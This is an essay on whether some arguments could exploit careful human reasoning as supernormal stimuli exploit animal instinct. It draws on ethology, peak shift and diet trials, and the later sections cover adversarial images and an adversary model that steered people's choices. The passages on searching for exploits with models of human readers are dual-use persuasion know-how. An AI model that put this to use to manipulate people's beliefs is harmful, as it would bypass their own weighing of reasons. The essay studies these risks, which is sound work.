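# Whether Some Arguments Can Exploit Human Reasoning as Supernormal Stimuli Exploit Instinct

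## The question and what would count as an exploit

A supernormal stimulus is an artificial object that draws a stronger response from an animal than the natural thing for which the response evolved. A herring gull chick pecks at its parent's beak to get food, but it will peck harder at a painted rod that never feeds it. Similarly, a person might meet an argument for a false conclusion, think about it for several weeks, look up some of the facts, discuss it with friends and end up convinced. In both cases, something draws a response for reasons that have little to do with the response's purpose, which is to get food in the chick's case and to believe what is true (or, in ethics, what one has good reason to believe) in the person's. But the chick reacts at once to a colour and a shape, while the person spent weeks examining the argument.

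A cue is a feature that is easy to judge and stands in for something harder to judge. The chick uses redness as a cue, and a reader may use the amount of detail in an argument, which is easier to notice than soundness. An exploit is an input that reliably triggers a response, or an argument that reliably wins assent, for reasons unrelated to what the response or assent should depend on. The question is whether human reasoning is vulnerable to exploits when people have time to think and can discuss the argument with others, and if so, how vulnerable.

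### Arguments that nobody has made yet

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) defines an argument as a structure in which some parts, the premises, support another part, the conclusion. In a deductively valid argument, if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. In most everyday arguments, the premises seem only to make the conclusion more likely, and the listener has to judge by how much. No mechanical procedure settles that judgement, so cues can influence it.

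An argument in this sense need not have an author. In *The Concept of an Argument*, the philosopher David Hitchcock holds that there are arguments nobody has ever thought of and nobody ever will. His basic unit of argument consists of one or more reasons, a target, and a marker of whether the reasons count for or against the target. An argument can be extended without limit by adding units that support its unsupported reasons, and the definition allows even the craziest combinations. Argument space is the set of all arguments that could be put to someone, including those nobody has yet made.

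If a thousand statements bear on some question, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to pick ten of them as reasons for one conclusion, even ignoring order, wording and sub-arguments. If ten billion people each read a different one of these arguments every day for ten thousand years, they would get through roughly one in seven million.

Nearly all of those combinations would move nobody, and even an infinite set can lack a member of a given kind, as the even numbers include no odd ones. So the count does not show that an exploit exists, but it does weaken the appeal to experience. Perhaps no argument in history has worked on careful people as the rod works on the chick. That would still be weak evidence about the arguments that people, with human skill and limited effort, have not yet thought to make.

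Experience has another weakness that a bigger sample would not fix. Someone permanently convinced by a bad argument will count it as a good one. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*, give the example of Immanuel Kant, who thought that women had no place in civil society and ranked the races by moral worth. The philosopher William MacAskill, whom they interview, thinks it extremely likely that people today accept comparable errors as common sense. Kant's case shows that an able person can reflect for a lifetime and keep a terrible conclusion. Custom and self-interest would explain his views at least as well as an argument would, so the case does not show that an argument caused or sustained them.

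### Four tests

An argument is an exploit of reflective reasoning, in the full sense, if it passes four tests:

1. It wins far more assent than ordinary arguments on the same question do.
2. The extra assent does not come from its soundness or from the evidence it presents.
3. It works repeatedly, and on many people.
4. It survives checking, discussion and a second look.

An argument must be unusually persuasive to count as an exploit, because a supernormal stimulus has to provoke a stronger response than the natural one. An argument about as persuasive as a decent newspaper column would not qualify.

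Strength alone is no vice, though. Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime convinces practically everyone who follows it, and it does so by being sound. To tell an exploit from a proof, one has to ask what would happen to people's assent if the conclusion were false and the presentation equally polished. If assent would stay where it was, the merits of the case were not producing it. (An exploit can therefore lead to a true conclusion, by luck.)

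It is hard to show that a persuasive argument lacks merit. The nearest familiar thing to an exploit is a fallacy, an argument that looks legitimate but isn't. One explanation the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives for why fallacies succeed is that most of them have reasonable counterparts. For example, attacking a witness's honesty is relevant if the case depends on the witness's word but irrelevant otherwise, and a listener may not be able to tell whether the case does. The philosopher Gerald Massey argued in 1981 that finding a valid form that fits an argument shows it is valid, but failing to find one proves nothing, because a better translation into logic might succeed. In his view, a critic can at most suspend judgement about a suspect argument. Massey's point is about logical form, so a critic can still show that a premise is false. Even so, the cleanest way to study exploits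 is to use questions with an independent check, meaning a way to learn whether the conclusion is true without relying on how convincing the argument is.

Requiring an argument to work on many people rules out the con artist who studies one victim for a year. It also makes transfer relevant, which is the degree to which an exploit found on one person or system works on others. Gull chicks of the same species share an instinct, so a rod that fools one will probably fool the next. Human persuasion seems to vary more, depending on the topic, how entrenched the listener's beliefs are, and whether the parties regard each other as knowledgeable and trustworthy. If all human persuasion varies this way, any given exploit would miss a good part of the population, and the people it missed could object.

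Many arguments are strong, unsound and widely effective but do not last. One comes from the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens a different door to reveal a goat and offers a swap. The argument "Two doors remain, so the chances are even and swapping gains nothing" persuades most people when they first hear it, and often persuades them more than the correct argument, on which swapping wins two times in three. It still persuades newcomers, but anyone can test it by playing the game fifty times with three playing cards and seeing that swapping wins more often than staying.

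A reflecting population is a group of people who deliberate over a long period before settling a question. For such a group, an argument's durability matters more than its first impression. Suppose one argument convinces 80% of people on first hearing, but a third of those still convinced change their minds in each round of review. After ten rounds, about 1.4% are still convinced. Suppose another argument convinces only 20% at first, but nobody it convinces later changes their mind, and it convinces 5% of the holdouts in each round. After ten rounds, 52% are convinced. The numbers are invented, but they show why a large effect measured minutes after someone reads a text is weak evidence about where a patient group would end up. The comparison with ordinary arguments should therefore come at the end of the process, since a slow exploit might look unremarkable on the first day.

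Sound arguments also last. An argument that passed all four tests would look the same as a sound one to people in the population, unless an independent check exposed it.

### Threats, bribes, drugs and affection

People who argue about "superpersuasion", which roughly means persuasive ability beyond any human's, sometimes use the word differently, with some including blackmail and others meaning only conversation. Threats, bribes, drugs and affection change what people say and do, and sometimes what they believe, but they are a different subject from argument. An argument works when a listener takes its premises as bearing on whether the conclusion is true or the action right. Threats and bribes give people a reason to comply but no reason to think the person making them is correct. Drugs need not involve reasons at all. Affection is harder to classify, because believing a friend who has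 been right about such things before is a use of evidence, while believing her because disagreement would hurt is not.

Several theorists of argument draw a similar line between convincing, which works through reasons, and persuading, which may be manipulative. Others, including Robert Nozick, doubt that this line separates what is coercive from what isn't, since trying to change someone's mind by argument may also infringe on their autonomy. Even if he is right, whether a message is an exploit depends on how it influences someone, and a strong argument may put a lot of pressure on listeners while still relying on their own weighing of reasons.

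Wording, order and the choice of which facts to mention count as part of the argument, because the listener takes them in while weighing the case. So does paltering, which is misleading someone by selecting and arranging true statements. A rough test for doubtful cases is whether the message would still convince a stranger if it were written down without the speaker's name or any reward or penalty. If it would, the argument itself is persuasive.

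### The long reflection

MacAskill and another philosopher, Toby Ord, have proposed that humanity as a whole should become a reflecting population before it does anything permanent. They call this period the long reflection. As MacAskill described it to Wiblin and Harris, humanity would first reduce its risk of extinction to practically zero. Then perhaps ten billion people would spend 10,000 years debating what is of value, before anyone settled the stars or steered civilisation in one particular direction. Ord, in an interview with Andy Fitch about his book *The Precipice* (2020), would also secure lasting safety first, and pictures a public conversation lasting centuries that people could join if they wished. *Long reflection*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, lists proposed lengths from centuries to millions of years.

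The proposal relies heavily on the idea that time and argument bring people closer to the truth. In passages collected by MichaelA (2020), in *Quotes about the long reflection*, MacAskill hopes that well-informed people with that much time would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one, and Ord wants a consensus that people a thousand years on would still accept. An argument that passed all four tests could produce exactly this consensus around a falsehood. Agreement would then be no evidence of truth, but people would still act on it, on a scale that made the action irreversible. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay in favour of the proposal, describes how nearly all the achievable value would be lost if pleasure is what matters and civilisation fills the universe with satisfied desires instead. When one society makes a moral mistake, others can see the results and learn from them,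 but if every society makes the same mistake, there are no others to do so.

It is unclear how likely this particular failure is. *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term future, lists "false but memetically powerful ideas" (ideas that spread well whether or not they are true) among the things that could block agreement on the right answer. But Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* casts doubt on whether people would converge even without any major blocker. If they would not, lasting disagreement may be the more likely failure. Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, asks whether humanity could reach or sustain the long reflection at all. The EA Forum entry records the objection that removing existential risk would require many of the irreversible decisions that the reflection was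 supposed to settle. The long reflection is still useful as a limiting case because few proposals allow so much time for correcting mistakes.

### Where a slow argument differs from a fast cue

Unlike the chick, the person in the opening example had time to think and could check the argument, ask others, and reverse their decision. Each of these is a reason to expect people to resist exploits better than chicks do, but none guarantees that they will.

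With more time, a first impression can fade and people can think of objections. They can also collect reasons for what they already believe, and anyone looking for a more persuasive argument has longer to find one.

Being able to check an argument is only as useful as the checks available. A reader can look up a date or rerun a calculation, but arguments can be any length, and the chance of an error grows with each step. If each step is 99% reliable and the errors are independent, a hundred steps will all be correct only about 37% of the time. A commenter on *For A Deep Reflection* raises this objection to long moral reflection in general, arguing that people who reason for a long time without trying anything out are likely to have gone wrong somewhere without noticing.

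Asking others helps if they would not have made the same mistake. John Stuart Mill and Harriet Taylor Mill thought that real disagreement forces people to examine their beliefs, and that beliefs that survive it are better grounded. But groups also suppress dissent to keep harmony, and discussion can push members further in the direction they already leaned.

A person can change their mind next year, and a chick that pecks at a rod loses only a moment. A whole population can reverse its conclusion only until it acts on it in a way it cannot undo. In an interview Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill warned against locking in today's best guesses, which may contain errors nobody can see yet. Ord, in a passage MichaelA quotes, suggests delaying choices that would close off many others, or requiring a large supermajority for them. A supermajority rule protects against a persuasive mistake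 only if enough people still doubt the conclusion when they vote.

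## How a supernormal stimulus works

The painted rod comes from experiments that the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleague A. C. Perdeck described in 1950. Herring gulls have a red spot on the lower beak, and chicks peck at it. Tinbergen and Perdeck showed newly hatched chicks slightly altered model heads and watched how much the chicks pecked. The chicks preferred long, narrow bills to normal ones and responded most strongly to the rod, which was thin and red with three white rings near its pointed tip.

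Tinbergen and Perdeck did not test their result statistically. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, repeated the comparison on a closely related species. She gave 31 incubator-hatched chicks, about a day old on average, thirty seconds with each model. They pecked at the rod an average of 21.7 times, about 27% more than the 17.1 times they pecked at a card model of a parent's head.

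In another experiment, with 22 chicks, the rod drew twice as many pecks as the head (20.9 against 10.4). Ross-Smith also added the rod's features to the ordinary head one at a time. Three white stripes on the bill raised the count to 17.1, and a red bill raised it to 13.9, though the increase for red could have been due to chance. Doubling the bill's length or making it as thin as the rod hardly changed the count. The four gains add up to about 11 pecks, close to the 10.5-peck difference between the rod and the head. The chicks seem to respond to each feature separately, and their responses add up, whether or not the features together look like a plausible parent.

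With a further 22 chicks, however, the rod drew only a slightly stronger response than the head (22.0 against 20.1), a difference well within chance. Most of the other models had at least three of the rod's features, and Ross-Smith suggests that so many attractive objects made the chicks peck more at everything. The size of a supernormal response can evidently depend on what else the animal has just seen.

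It is also unclear what the rod is a supernormal version of, so an experimenter can find an exploit without knowing which response it triggers. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought that a crouching chick first sees its parent's beak from below, where the red spot looks long and thin. But Ross-Smith's chicks pecked no more at a model of the beak's underside than at the side view. She found some support for the idea that the rod looks like food, since parents bring young chicks reddish, segmented worms. Earlier researchers had also noticed that chicks peep at models of heads but stay fairly quiet while pecking hard at rods. Ross-Smith could not rule out that the preference is an accident of the chick's nervous system.

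### The correction to Tinbergen's data

Tinbergen also tested which colour of beak patch chicks preferred, and textbooks often say they preferred red. According to Machteld (2013), a former student of the biologist Carel ten Cate, ten Cate came across the original data sheets at Leiden University and found that they didn't match what Tinbergen later published. In the original data, chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one. Tinbergen decided that he had shown the red patch too often and that the chicks had lost interest in it. According to a news report reposted on the blog *Life in Newburgh on Ythan*, he then showed red and black equally often, found that chicks pecked more at red, and used that result to adjust the earlier figures. He was open about the adjustment at first but left it out of his books of 1951 and 1953.

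Ten Cate, Bruins, den Ouden and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, repeated the experiment with replicas of the old models. The chicks favoured red when they saw all the colours equally often, but not when they saw red more often than the others. Tinbergen had therefore been right about the chicks, although he never carried out the experiment he described. The correction applies only to the patch experiment and doesn't affect the rod result.

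In the replication, the extra showings of red also made the chicks lose interest in it disproportionately, so a cue can wear out. Even at a day or two old, a chick has a crude form of the second look that the fourth test for an exploit requires.

### Eggs and butterflies

Tinbergen offered oystercatchers, a kind of shorebird, a choice between an egg the size of their own, a herring gull's egg and a dummy twice as long as the gull's. They mostly chose the dummy, which was far too big for them to incubate. Ringed plovers lay light brown eggs with dark brown speckles, but in a 1937 experiment they preferred white dummies with black speckles. Ghirlanda and Enquist, who discuss the experiment in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, think the birds were responding to contrast with the sandy nest, but they call this explanation provisional because the experimenters tried no other dummies.

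The biologist Dietrich Magnus (1958) studied male silver-washed fritillaries, orange butterflies that find females partly by the flicker of their wings. He built mechanical dummies that could flicker much faster than any female. The males became more interested as the flicker sped up, until it reached about 140 flashes a second, compared with roughly ten for a real female. At about that speed the butterfly's eye can no longer separate the flashes, so the limit seems to be set by the males' eyesight rather than their preference.

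### Peak shift

In these cases the preference evolved, so nobody can see how it came about. Experimenters can create a similar bias by training. When an animal learns that one stimulus brings a reward and a similar one does not, it often responds most to a third stimulus, which differs from the unrewarded one in the same way as the rewarded one does, but by more. Psychologists call this peak shift.

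H. M. Hanson (1959) provided the classic demonstration. He trained pigeons to peck at a key lit with yellowish-green light (550 nanometres) by rewarding them with food. Some groups also saw a second light of slightly longer wavelength, and pecking at that one earned nothing. Hanson then showed the birds a range of colours. Pigeons trained only on the rewarded light pecked most at about 550, but those that had learned to ignore the second light pecked most at around 540, a colour that had never brought them food. The closer the unrewarded light was to the rewarded one, the further the peak moved.

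The usual explanation, which *Developmental Designs and Adult Functions of Cortical Maps in Multiple Modalities* also gives, is that training creates two opposing tendencies. The rewarded stimulus creates a tendency to respond, and the unrewarded stimulus creates a tendency to hold back. Each tendency spreads to similar stimuli in a bell-shaped curve, and the animal's response is the difference between the two.

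As an example, put the rewarded stimulus at 0 on some scale and the unrewarded one at −1, and let the tendency to hold back be half as strong. Then

net response at x = exp(−x²/2) − 0.5 exp(−(x + 1)²/2)

| x | Tendency to respond | Tendency to hold back | Net response |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (unrewarded) | 0.607 | 0.500 | 0.107 |
| 0 (rewarded) | 1.000 | 0.303 | 0.697 |
| 0.3 | 0.956 | 0.215 | 0.741 |
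| 1 | 0.607 | 0.068 | 0.539 |

The net response peaks near 0.3, at about 0.74, compared with 0.70 at the rewarded value. The peak moves because the curve for the tendency to respond is flat at its top, while the curve for the tendency to hold back is still falling steeply. A step from 0 to 0.1 reduces the tendency to respond by only 0.005 but the tendency to hold back by 0.030.

The animal responds correctly to both stimuli it was trained on, strongly to the rewarded one and weakly to the unrewarded one. Its preference for 0.3 is a side effect of learning to tell them apart. The effect is small, about 6% in this example, and moving the unrewarded value out to −2 reduces it to less than 1%.

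If there is an unrewarded stimulus on each side of the rewarded one, the two tendencies to hold back cancel out, and responses still peak at the rewarded stimulus. *When time matters* cites an experiment on people that found no shift with this design. Punishing errors on the exaggerated side can therefore remove the bias.

Subtracting two bell curves cannot be the whole explanation. In *Generalization of color by chickens*, chicks that had learned a fine colour discrimination showed a smaller shift than chicks that had learned a coarse one, the reverse of Hanson's pattern. No pair of bell curves produces a response that keeps rising indefinitely, as responses to loudness and brightness often do. In one experiment that Ghirlanda and Enquist discuss, some rats learned to respond to a noise of 87 decibels but not to one of 78, and others learned the reverse. In both groups, responses kept rising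 as the noise moved past the rewarded level, away from the unrewarded one.

Ghirlanda and Enquist suggest describing a stimulus by how strongly it activates each receptor in the sense organ. The overlap between two stimuli is the product of their activations at each receptor, summed over all receptors. A stimulus's score is its overlap with the rewarded stimulus minus its overlap with the unrewarded one, and an animal should respond more to stimuli with higher scores. For example, if a rewarded sound activates two receptors at levels 0.5 and 0.2, and an unrewarded sound activates both at 0.2, the rewarded sound scores 0.29 − 0.14 = 0.15. A louder sound that has never been rewarded, at 0.9 and 0.2, scores 0.49 − 0.22 = 0.27. The scores only rank stimuli, but they show why an exaggerated version of a stimulus can draw a much stronger response than the original.

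Changing a light's colour mostly shifts activation from some receptors to others, so the total stays about the same. *A century of generalization* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2003), a review of the evidence, found that with changes of this kind, the response peaks close to the familiar stimulus and is not much stronger there than at the familiar stimulus itself. When total stimulation increases, the response often keeps growing and can become considerably stronger. The pattern holds for insects, fish, birds and mammals, including humans, and for both learned and inherited responses. The review found no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormal stimulation.

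The persuasive features of arguments could be of either kind. If the best mix of tone, length and evidence works like a colour, a novel mix might do only slightly better than a good familiar one. If persuasion depends instead on the amount of something, such as claim density (the number of fact-checkable claims in one conversation), there may be more room for exaggeration, though listeners may get tired or suspicious. Exaggeration also had a limit for Ross-Smith's chicks, which preferred rods 3 to 4.5 millimetres thick and pecked less at the thickest ones.

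### Why evolution leaves the error in place

Derenne lists the psychologist John Staddon among those who have linked peak shift to supernormal preferences. Staddon argued in 1975 that natural selection can only correct responses to things that animals actually meet. A bird that sits on pebbles or undersized eggs leaves fewer offspring, so selection works against responding to objects that are too small. If giant eggs never turn up in nests, a bird that would prefer one loses nothing. Selection then pushes the preference away from small objects without stopping it at the normal size. In effect, this is like Hanson's training, with an unrewarded stimulus on only one side of the rewarded one.

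The biologists Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak (1993) found something similar in computer simulations. They evolved simple artificial neural networks to respond to some images and not to others, by repeatedly making random changes and keeping the networks that did best. When shown new images, the networks responded more strongly to some of them than to any image they had evolved to recognise. Enquist and Arak called these hidden preferences, because nobody can observe them until the right stimulus appears. Marian Dawkins and Tim Guilford objected in 1995 that networks this simple are a poor guide to how animals recognise things. Their objection limits what the simulations can show about real birds, but they still show that a system can perform well on everything it has encountered and be easy to exploit with something new.

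### When a cue can be exploited

Taken together, these cases suggest four conditions for exploiting a cue:

1. The animal or person relies on a cue in place of the goal itself.
2. The response keeps rising when the cue goes beyond its natural range.
3. Nothing has punished errors in that range.
4. Exaggerating the cue is cheap.

Natural cues are reliable partly because producing them takes resources. The red spot on a gull's beak is coloured by carotenoids, pigments that the bird has to get from its food, and Ross-Smith cites studies in which gulls in better condition had larger or more intensely coloured spots. Ross-Smith made her rods by painting knitting needles, so their colour had no connection to a bird's condition.

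Some arguments meet the first condition. A juror who can't check what happened may judge testimony by how detailed it is. Detail is useful evidence as long as someone who was there can supply it more easily than someone who has to invent it and keep it consistent. If inventing consistent detail becomes easy, detail becomes much weaker evidence, although the juror may take a while to notice.

The third condition is more doubtful. People have told one another elaborate lies for as long as they have talked, so listeners have had many chances to learn from their mistakes, whereas oystercatchers had no such chances with giant eggs. But listeners have learned only from the kinds of argument that people have actually made. Image classifiers can fail badly on images that researchers optimise by computer to fool them, which suggests that people could also badly misjudge arguments unlike any they have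 met.

### Ultra-processed food

An opinion piece in The Scientist lists French fries, sugary drinks and diatribes about menacing enemies as supernormal stimuli that humans make for themselves. The experimental evidence is far stronger for food than for diatribes.

Kevin Hall and colleagues (2019), in *Ultra-Processed Diets Cause Excess Calorie Intake and Weight Gain*, kept 20 adults in a research hospital for four weeks. Each person spent two weeks on ultra-processed food, meaning industrial products such as packaged snacks and reconstituted meat, and two weeks on minimally processed food, in random order. Both diets offered the same amounts of calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt, and people could eat as much as they wanted. On the ultra-processed diet they ate about 500 more calories a day and gained 0.9 kilograms, while on the other diet they lost 0.9 kilograms.

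The trial was small and short, and it took place in a hospital ward, where people don't normally eat. The diets also differed in ways other than processing. To match the diets' fibre, the researchers had to dissolve some of it in drinks, which left the solid ultra-processed food with nearly twice as many calories per gram. People also ate it faster.

The participants also rated the two diets as about equally pleasant. If ultra-processed food worked like the red rod, they would probably have liked it more. People may finish soft, calorie-dense food before they begin to feel full. A cue would still be failing outside the conditions in which it evolved, but it would be the cue to stop eating rather than the one that attracts people to food.

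A longer trial found a weaker effect. In *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed food diets following healthy dietary guidelines*, Samuel Dicken and colleagues (2025) had 55 adults in England eat minimally processed food for eight weeks and ultra-processed food for another eight, while living at home. Both diets met national guidelines on healthy eating. People lost about 2% of their weight on minimally processed food and 1% on ultra-processed food. Better ingredients were enough to turn the weight gain seen on ultra-processed food in the shorter trial into a loss.

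### Whether knowing about the trick helps

People who know all this still overeat. Learning how a manufacturer designed a crisp does not change its taste, much as measuring two lines in an optical illusion does not make them look equal. Knowledge helps mainly beforehand, when someone is deciding whether to buy the crisps.

A fallacy seems easier to overcome. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who had been a politically active philosophy student. About 85% of the people they asked thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The added detail makes the description fit Linda better but lowers its probability. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould wrote that he knew the right answer and still felt drawn to the wrong one. He could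 still answer correctly because he had a rule that settled the question regardless of what he felt.

So knowing about an exploit can keep someone from reaching the wrong conclusion, even if they still feel drawn to it. But they need to know the particular error. Someone who knows only that some very convincing arguments are exploits can't tell which ones are, and if they discount every convincing argument, they will reject sound ones too.

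Rules can also mislead people. According to *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules*, peak shift emerges when something hinders people from using a rule, which suggests that explicit reasoning protects against it. But *When time matters* describes an account in which peak shift in a group of people comes from averaging two strategies. Some people respond to whatever resembles the rewarded stimulus, while others have inferred a relation such as "the greener, the better". The second strategy has no built-in limit, so people who use it should respond most strongly to the greenest stimulus. A careful reader whose rule is that more evidence is better could similarly be misled by someone who supplies a large amount of poor evidence.

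### Birds that learned to reject the cuckoo

Animals can also evolve defences against exploitation. The common cuckoo lays its eggs in other birds' nests and leaves the hosts to raise its young. In experiments published in 1989, Nicholas Davies and Michael Brooke put model eggs into the nests of many species. Species that cuckoos could use as hosts often threw out eggs that looked unlike their own, while species that cuckoos can't use, because they nest in small holes or feed their young on seeds, mostly accepted them. Meadow pipits and wagtails in Iceland, where there are no cuckoos, rejected fewer odd eggs than the same species in Britain. This fits Staddon's argument well, since the defence is strongest where accepting odd eggs has harmed the birds.

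But the defence is narrow, since a reed warbler that would throw out an odd egg will still feed a cuckoo chick several times its own size. Ross-Smith gives cuckoo chicks as a natural example of supernormality because their large, colourful mouths and intense begging may stimulate hosts more than the hosts' own young do. She notes that some of the evidence is against this.

The biologist Arnon Lotem argued in 1993 that learning to recognise chicks could leave cuckoos' hosts worse off. A young cuckoo pushes everything else out of the nest. If a pair learned what their own young look like from a first brood that was only a cuckoo, they would reject their own chicks for the rest of their lives. People who learned what good reasoning looks like from an exploitative argument would face the same problem, because they would judge every later argument, including any correction, by the wrong standard.

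Host birds evolved their defences over many generations of lost broods, whereas people can warn each other about an argument within a day. But someone must first discover that the argument is an exploit. The birds had an independent check that people may lack, because hosts that raised a cuckoo left fewer descendants even if they never noticed anything wrong.

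## Exploits found by search, and what more time to look or calculate does

Experimenters have mostly found supernormal stimuli like the red rod by guessing which features to exaggerate. A computer program called an optimiser can search for them instead. It makes a small change to a picture or a message, measures the response, keeps the change if the response grew, and repeats. It could uncover hidden preferences like those in Enquist and Arak's simulated networks without anyone knowing in advance what they were.

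### What a search needs

An optimiser needs a score to increase, such as how often the target makes a chosen mistake, and a way to find out how each change affects the score. The easiest targets are programs that the attacker can copy. An image classifier, for example, is a program that calculates the probability of each label from a picture's pixels. With a copy, the optimiser can work out which way to shift every pixel to make a wrong label more likely. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example, and the change can be too faint for people to see.

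Faint changes to a picture can have a large effect because there are so many of them. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose each number affects a classifier's score equally strongly, some upwards and some downwards, and all of them change by the same tiny amount. If the directions of the changes are random, most of the effects cancel out, and the total typically grows only with the square root of the number of changes. An optimiser can choose the directions so that all the effects add up, which moves the score about 388 times as far (the square root of 150,528) as random changes typically would. Real classifiers are more complicated, but this is one reason why they can tolerate a lot of random noise in a picture and still be fooled by a small, well-chosen change.

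An argument also contains many small choices of wording, order and evidence. If it had a thousand and their effects simply added up, choosing them all well would move a reader about 32 times as far as choosing them at random. The effects probably don't simply add up, since a reader who notices one slanted word may start to distrust the others.

Attackers who can't copy the target can test changes on it directly, which takes many trials. Or they can build a model of it, search for an exploit that works on the model, and hope that it transfers to the target. An exploit that fools several different models is more likely to transfer.

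Nobody can copy a person, so someone looking for an argument that exploits careful readers would have to test arguments on people or search using a model of them. Testing on people is slow because it has to measure whether they still agree after weeks of checking and discussion. A search that needed 100 rounds of improvement, each taking a month to measure, would take more than eight years, however many people took part. Measuring agreement on the same day would be much faster but would favour arguments that make a strong first impression. Searching with a model is quick, and researchers have already trained models on persuasive conversations to score new messages. But the model would have to predict people's later judgments as well as their first reactions.

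### Altered pictures, from a fraction of a second to unlimited viewing

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether exploits that work on classifiers also work on people. They altered photographs until ten classifiers mistook, say, a cat for a dog. To imitate the human eye, they relied mainly on an extra layer that blurred the parts of a picture the eye sees less sharply. Two other classifiers, not used in the search, made the intended mistakes between 57% and 89% of the time.

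Then 38 people saw the photographs for about 0.07 seconds each, followed by a series of random patterns, and pressed a button to say which of two things they had seen. They made more mistakes with the altered photographs than with the originals. To check whether the alterations had simply spoiled the pictures, Elsayed and colleagues also added each alteration upside down, which barely affected classifiers. Of the 35 people who sorted cats from dogs, 22 did worse with the alteration the right way up than upside down. So did 16 of 24 with spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 with broccoli and cabbage.

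In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane altered towards a dog. They chose the intended answer more often than chance, but the bias was statistically clear only in their quicker responses. Perhaps taking longer helped them resist, or perhaps they answered quickly when an alteration happened to work well on them.

Elsayed and colleagues judged that the alterations generally did not fool people who had unlimited time to look, and offered two explanations. People with time may be harder to fool because the brain can feed its first interpretation back and check it against the picture. Or they may be just as easy to fool, but with different pictures, which a search on classifiers without such feedback would not find. Similarly, if an argument made to exploit hasty readers fails on careful ones, a search aimed at careful readers might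 still find one that works.

A better model of human vision made the effect on people far stronger. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) used classifiers trained on adversarial examples until very small changes no longer fooled them. Larger changes still fooled them, and also tended to look meaningful to people. The researchers limited the total change to less than a quarter of the typical difference between two photographs. People saw each picture for 0.2 seconds and chose among nine kinds of animal.

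After the search altered the images, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original animal. When the search aimed at a particular animal, people named it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Changes of the same size from an ordinary classifier had almost no effect, and blending in part of a real photograph of the intended animal also had almost none. Varying the viewing time from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds made little difference.

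It is debatable whether these pictures are exploits. If an artist paints a dog over a cat, people who see a dog have made no mistake. Gaziv and colleagues counted an answer as an error if it differed from the original photograph's label, but some of the altered pictures may have become pictures of something else. Elsayed and colleagues noted that showing that people with unlimited time had been fooled would require a better standard of truth, independent of people's own labels.

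Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit. In three experiments, each with nearly 400 people, participants saw two slightly different versions of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. Both versions stayed on the screen until the participant answered. Participants chose the version altered in the intended direction more often than chance, by about 4 percentage points in one experiment and about 6 in the other two. A change of 2 brightness levels out of 255 was enough to produce a measurable bias. In one experiment, people made the intended choice 52% of the time at that level, while a classifier not used in the search made it 85.3% of the time.

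These questions had no right answer, since neither omelette picture showed a cat. When people saw one altered picture and had to say what it showed, they made few mistakes. So the alterations could influence a choice that nothing else settled, but rarely overrode clear evidence. In a separate test with stronger alterations and also no time limit, people confused cats and dogs in 13.5% of the altered pictures and 8.9% of the control pictures. A small effect therefore remained with unlimited time, though the alterations may have caused some of it by hiding useful parts of the photograph. An influence too weak to matter for one person can still be reliable across a population, as Veerabadran and colleagues point out, and a shift of 4 points could decide a close vote.

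Results with other kinds of adversarial picture are mixed. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people can often anticipate which label a machine will give, even for pictures that look like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that this agreement was weak and varied a lot between people and pictures. Much of it seemed to come from educated guesses based on features such as colour, and agreement fell almost to chance when they controlled for the choice of pictures and answers. Both studies used pictures designed to fool machines. Whether such pictures affect people in the same way seems to depend heavily on how closely the model used in the search resembles human vision.

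### Pictures evolved for single neurons

With enough trials, a search can be run directly on living neurons. In 2019 Carlos Ponce and colleagues recorded from neurons in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys while the animals looked at pictures from a generator, a neural network that turns a list of numbers into an image. A genetic algorithm kept the lists whose pictures made a neuron fire most, recombined them with small random changes, and used the new lists to produce the next set of pictures. The evolved pictures drew stronger responses than large numbers of natural photographs did. Some looked like faces or animals, and others looked like nothing recognisable.

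Xiao and Kreiman (2020) later evaluated the method systematically on artificial neurons in *XDream*. It needs no model of the neuron it is searching on, but it does need a good generator. According to *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, the generator can produce a vast number of combinations of contours, colours and textures, many of which resemble parts of real objects. Searching among these is much easier than searching among all possible arrangements of pixels, nearly all of which look like static. A language model could be the generator for arguments, because nearly everything it writes is at least readable.

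Ponce's results show that a supernormal stimulus can exist for one part of a visual system. They don't show whether the rest of the system would correct for it, because a neuron's strong firing isn't itself a mistake and the monkeys did not have to decide anything.

### Steering people's choices

Recognising an animal takes hardly any reasoning, but Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, applied the same approach to choices. They trained a neural network on records of people doing a simple task until it could predict what someone would do next. Then they trained a second program, the adversary, to steer this model's choices, and tested the adversary on people.

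In one task, people chose between two squares 100 times, hoping for a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would give a reward if chosen. It had to assign 25 rewards to each square over the whole task, yet people chose the square it was promoting about 70% of the time. It achieved this mostly by timing, assigning rewards to the promoted square while people were forming a habit, and to the other square when people were unlikely to choose it and so would not see them. The effect resembles paltering, since the rewards people saw were real but gave a false picture of which square was more rewarding.

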